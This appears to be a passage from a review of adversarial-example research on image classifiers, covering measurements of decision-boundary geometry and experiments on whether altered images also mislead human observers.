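Superposition is one possible explanation for these changes. If adversarial training forces a network to store fewer overlapping features, its individual units should respond to fewer unrelated things. Gorton and Lewis cite earlier findings that units in adversarially trained networks more often correspond to concepts people can name. This explanation also predicts a loss of clean accuracy, because the network has given up some useful features to reduce the overlap. But a network that relied less on faint patterns for some other reason could also have clearer gradients and units, so these observations don't show that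 superposition is the cause.

### Measuring the decision boundary

Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples lie in small pockets, while the linear explanation implies broad regions of error. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the boundary in many directions. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test pictures, they searched for the smallest change that caused an error, then for the smallest such change perpendicular to the first, and so on until they had 50, all perpendicular to one another.

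Some earlier studies had built perpendicular changes and then clipped the pixel values to the valid range. Paiton and colleagues found that clipping altered the angles so much that none of the pairs they checked were still perpendicular. Their own search kept every picture within the valid range from the start. It finds the changes one at a time and can miss shorter ones, so its distances are upper limits.

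They compared two ResNet-50 networks, one trained in the ordinary way and the other adversarially with an L2 budget of 0.5. This is how accuracy fell as the attacker moved along the closest direction or the tenth closest:

| L2 length of change | Ordinary, closest | Ordinary, tenth | Adversarial, closest | Adversarial, tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
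| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 17.3% |

A change of length 0.5 in any of the first ten directions was enough to fool the ordinary network on every picture. Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the pictures in all ten directions. The changes were still hard to see in the ordinary network's fiftieth direction, but they became noticeable at around the robust network's twentieth.

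To test the space between these directions, the team tried 100 random mixtures of them for each picture. The boundary was usually about as close along the mixtures, and its distance grew smoothly as the team included more directions. This is strong evidence against isolated pockets, at least around these pictures. In some cases, though, the boundary was much further away between two directions. The team also had to leave out mixtures that reached the boundary only outside the valid range of pixel values. For the ordinary network, this sometimes excluded more than half of the mixtures.

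Fifty directions are fewer than 2% of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 picture. The search stopped at fifty because going further needed too much computation, so there could be many more. The results support the idea that errors form large connected regions, but not the much stronger claim that a class fills almost every dimension.

The number of close directions also depends on the data. On MNIST, the search found fewer than 30 such directions for more than 95% of the test digits. Paiton and colleagues think this is because most pixels in a digit are near black or white, so an attacker can only lighten the dark ones and darken the light ones.

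Adversarial training also made the boundary flatter. The team measured this at 50 pictures, using versions of the networks with smooth units so that curvature was well defined. The ordinary network's boundary tended to bend away from the picture. Because the adversarially trained network is harder to fool, a flat boundary can't by itself be what makes a network fragile. This doesn't directly contradict the linear explanation, since a boundary can be flat even when the score changes unevenly on either side of it.

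A second, much wider network gave mostly similar results, and the training method affected the boundary more than the architecture did. Around most pictures, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a greater variety of wrong classes nearby than the ordinary one, but in the wider network this was true for only six of the ten classes. We might have expected less variety in a robust network, with most confusions between similar animals or vehicles.

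However, the changes looked more meaningful. To make the robust network label a boat as a car, the attack added marks that looked like wheels. One of these boats could pass for a car at first glance after a change of length 1.12, while a horse changed by slightly more, 1.20, was still clearly a horse. These are the researchers' own impressions of a few pictures, but they suggest that the length of a change is a poor guide to whether it would mislead a person.

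## Tests of the same images on people

An adversarial example must keep its correct label, and for photographs people decide what that label is. Researchers often check the label by looking at a few altered images themselves, as Paiton and colleagues did with their pictures of boats and horses. Others have run experiments on participants who don't know how an attack changed the images.

Testing whether adversarial images fool people requires a correct answer that doesn't depend on the participants' responses, because otherwise no response could be wrong. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) used the label people had given the unaltered photograph and assumed that the label stays correct after a small change to the image.

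### Brief viewing

Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's answer, so Elsayed and colleagues altered ImageNet photographs to fool ten networks at once and relied on the effect transferring to people. They gave each network a first layer that blurs the picture away from the centre of gaze, as the eye does.

Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns, and chose between two classes such as cat and dog. With so little time, people make mistakes even on unaltered pictures, so a small extra effect is easier to detect. The brain also has little time to use feedback from later stages of vision to earlier ones, and the ten networks lack such feedback.

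The attack could change each pixel value by up to 32 levels, four times the usual CIFAR-10 limit, and people could see the changes. To test whether visible noise alone caused errors, the team also flipped each change upside down before adding it to its picture. People made more errors when the change was the right way up. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) later put the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points.

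Flipping doesn't rule out the possibility that the original change, which lines up with the object, simply hides an important part, such as an ear. So Elsayed and colleagues also showed people pictures that belonged to neither class, such as an airplane altered towards "dog", and asked them to choose between cat and dog. Hiding part of an airplane shouldn't make it look more like a dog than a cat, but people still chose the targeted class more than half the time for all three pairs of classes tested.

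Elsayed and colleagues thought that people with unlimited time would generally see the original class, and suggested that feedback in the brain might protect them. A later test by Veerabadran and colleagues weakens this idea. About 50 people with unlimited time to tell cats from dogs mislabelled 13.5% of the altered pictures and 8.9% of the flipped controls. That gap is about as large as the one under brief viewing, although hidden details may explain some of it.

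### Guessing the network's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can work out which label a network gave to a picture. They recruited 1,800 people online for eight experiments and set no time limit. In most experiments, participants learned that a machine had given "surprising answers" and tried to guess them. Many of the pictures were abstract patterns or static from Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015). In the first experiment, people chose between the network's label and a random alternative, and agreed with the network 74% of the time.

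For most experiments, Zhou and Firestone reported the share of participants who did better than chance, which was often close to 90%. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this measure makes weak agreement look strong. When there were 48 pictures and 48 possible labels, two matches were enough to count as better than chance. Blindfolded participants would have scored about 45% on the same measure. The average agreement was much lower:

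| Pictures | Number of choices | Average agreement with the network | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns | 2 | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns | 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Static | 8 | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with noise in one corner | 2 | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D objects with altered surfaces | 2 | 59.6% | 50% |

The choice of alternatives also matters. A network labelled a picture of a bright orange curve "volcano". Most random alternatives look nothing like an orange curve, so people can eliminate them. Dujmović and colleagues instead offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which fit the curve about as well. Across ten such pictures, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random and 28.5% when they were similar-looking. Guessing would give 25%. The team picked the similar-looking alternatives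 by hand to be tempting, so 28.5% probably underestimates agreement, just as the figures with random alternatives overestimate it.

Dujmović and colleagues also used a gradient attack on two ImageNet networks to make new pictures of static. People matched these to the networks' labels no better than chance overall, and not significantly better than chance on any single picture. So people can often see some resemblance between a strange picture and the network's label, but whether they do depends on how the attacker made the picture.

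Zhou and Firestone doubted that their result would extend to faint changes spread over a whole photograph. They argued that people might miss these because of the limits of their eyesight, which would be little evidence of how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues replied that many attacks fool networks with changes that people see clearly but ignore, such as changes to an object's colour or pose.

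### Very small changes

Veerabadran and colleagues tested faint changes directly, with no time limit and a maximum change per pixel of between 2 and 16 levels. They showed people two altered copies of the same photograph side by side and asked which looked more like a given class. Both copies have the same obvious content, so that content can't explain a preference for one over the other.

Their most informative experiment, with 389 people, used photographs that belonged to neither of the two target classes. A photograph might show an omelette, with one copy altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People had to choose the more cat-like copy in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like copy in others. People's choices changed with the question, so a general preference for the sharper or noisier copy can't explain the result.

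The effect was tiny. At a budget of two levels, people chose the copy that matched the question on 52% of trials. A network that the team hadn't used to make the pictures did so on 85.3%. If the alteration settled the choice on a share $q$ of trials and the rest were coin tosses, the expected rate would be

$$q + \frac{1-q}{2}.$$

This gives a $q$ of 4% for people and about 71% for the network. Larger changes affected people more, but even at 16 levels people made few errors when simply asked to name the object.

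To test whether the effect depended on network design, the team made pictures with convolutional networks and with transformers, which compare distant parts of a picture directly. People followed the alteration on 51.5% of trials with the convolutional networks' pictures and 52.5% with the transformers'. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same subtle statistics of natural pictures. This fits the view that some non-robust features are real patterns in the data, and suggests that people have at least some sensitivity to them.

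### Images made against robust networks

All of these effects came from attacks on ordinary networks or were too weak to change what most people saw. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reported much larger effects with adversarially trained networks. In an online experiment, 119 people saw altered ImageNet photographs for 200 milliseconds each and then chose among nine animal categories.

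The team ran PGD against ResNet-50 networks with L2 budgets of up to 30. When the largest changes were made using a network adversarially trained at a budget of 3, people chose a class other than the original about 90% of the time. When the attack aimed at a particular class, people reported that class 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

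Gaziv and colleagues call a budget of 30 small because random changes of that length barely affect what people recognise and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. But people can notice a change and still identify the object correctly. A change of length 30, spread evenly over a picture's 150,528 values, shifts each value by about 20 brightness levels. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 per value allows a length of at most about 6.

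| Pictures made against | Size of change per value | Viewing time | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten ordinary networks (Elsayed and colleagues) | Up to 32 levels | 63 or 71 ms | 4 to 9 points more errors than with flipped changes |
| Six ordinary networks (Veerabadran and colleagues) | Up to 2 levels | Unlimited | Chose the targeted copy 52% of the time (chance 50%) |
| One ordinary network (Gaziv and colleagues) | About 20 levels | 200 ms | No shift towards the target class |
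| One robust network (Gaziv and colleagues) | About 20 levels | 200 ms | Reported the target class 60% of the time (chance 11%) |

### Shared features or more visible changes?

The last two rows have the same budget and task, so the length of the change can't explain the difference between them. Gaziv and colleagues also blended in a random photograph of the target class until the change reached the same length. At typical distances between photographs, the added one makes up about 23% of the mixture. The blend didn't make people report the target class more often. Changes made using a robust network therefore influence people's answers far more than blends or ordinary attacks of the same length.

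The team altered the same photograph towards eight different classes, and people tended to report whichever class the attack targeted, so the robust network's changes did more than damage the picture. The network must have learned some of the patterns that people use to recognise these animals. The horses and dogs that emerged from static in robust networks also suggest this.

Changes of equal length can still differ in how visible they are. An attack on an ordinary network can put much of its change into fine grain, which people see poorly, while an attack on a robust network can add an outline or a patch of fur. The changes made to fool the robust network may well be more noticeable, partly because that network relies on the same patterns as people. To separate the two explanations further, researchers could flip or move those changes, or match the pictures by how easily people notice the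 changes.

It is also unclear whether these participants made mistakes. If an attack turns a picture of a frog into a convincing picture of a dog, "dog" may be the right answer, as with the invalid pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues removed from their benchmark. The brief nine-way test can't distinguish someone who still sees a frog, but with dog-like markings, from someone who sees only a dog. Asking people to describe the pictures with unlimited time would help to settle this.

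Visibility is much less likely to explain the tiny effect that Veerabadran and colleagues found with a budget of two levels. That result, from their weakest attack, is therefore their best evidence that people and classifiers share features. At a budget of 16 levels, people also preferred pictures made to fool transformers to those made to fool convolutional networks. The changes made for transformers followed the edges of objects more closely, so the structure of a change matters as well as its size.

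### Pictures that look the same only to the network

A network can also treat two pictures as the same when people see completely different things in them. In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that a person can't tell apart, such as certain mixtures of coloured light. A model metamer is a picture that produces nearly the same values as another picture in some layer of a network.

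In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made model metamers by starting from static and changing it until the values in a chosen layer of a network matched those for a photograph. Later layers then matched too, so the network gave both pictures the same label. About 20 people in each experiment sorted the resulting images into 16 classes.

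People could recognise metamers made from early layers, which stayed close to the original photograph. Metamers from the last layers of ten ordinary networks often looked like noise, and people did little better than the 6% expected from guessing. Five of these networks had trained on larger datasets than the usual ImageNet. Training on the repainted pictures of Stylized-ImageNet didn't make the metamers easier to recognise, and neither did training without labels.

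Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, though still harder than real photographs. Training with random changes of the same size did not help, so the improvement depended on changes chosen to fool the network. But among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers. Networks that did better on the damaged pictures of ImageNet-C did not have significantly more recognisable metamers either. A network can therefore become harder to fool and still be insensitive to differences that are obvious to people.

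Other networks also usually failed to recognise an ordinary network's late-layer metamers. Feather and colleagues infer that each network ignores some differences between images that other networks do not. Many adversarial examples, by contrast, fool several networks at once. Patterns in shared training data alone cannot easily explain why the metamers are specific to one network. The search shows that unrecognisable metamers exist, but it may not sample a network's metamers evenly, so it does not establish what share of them are unrecognisable.

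### Is the comparison fair?

Most of these experiments make people choose from a fixed list, as a classifier does. Zhou and Firestone point out that a person can say a cloud looks like a dog without believing it is one, whereas a classifier has only one way to answer. A forced choice removes this difference. It can reveal a weak influence that people would never mention, but it can't show that they would make the same error in ordinary life.

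People and networks also receive different inputs. A network gets exact pixel values, while a person sees a screen through eyes with limited sharpness, and online participants view different screens from different distances. Veerabadran and colleagues cite Firestone's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it shows in a test. Someone might not respond to a faint pattern because he can't see it, even if he would use it if it were clearer.

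The sample sizes also limit the conclusions. Veerabadran and colleagues tested nearly 400 people in each main experiment, but Elsayed and colleagues had 38 participants and Feather and colleagues about 20 per experiment. Gaziv and colleagues required answers from only two people per picture, which is enough for averages over many pictures but gives little information about any one picture.

The largest inequality is that researchers can follow a network's gradient to its weak points, but can attack people only with pictures made for something else. Gaziv and colleagues therefore compared people with a second robust network, trained from a different random start, whose gradient the attack hadn't used. People typically needed a change about twice as large to make errors at the same rate. The comparison at two levels, 52% against 85.3%, is fair in the same way, because neither the people nor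 the test network had supplied the gradient. But the test network probably had more in common with the attacked networks than a person does.

An attacker could in principle search for a person's weak points using only the person's answers. But HopSkipJumpAttack needed about 1,000 answers for a single small CIFAR-10 picture, and each participant in the brief-viewing study gave only 140 to 950 answers in the whole study. People also get tired and remember what they have seen. *MAME*, a method for finding metamers, uses people's responses to guide the search, but such a search still lacks the thousands of exact gradients available for a network. Gaziv and colleagues therefore treat their figures as lower limits on how easily small changes can alter what people see.
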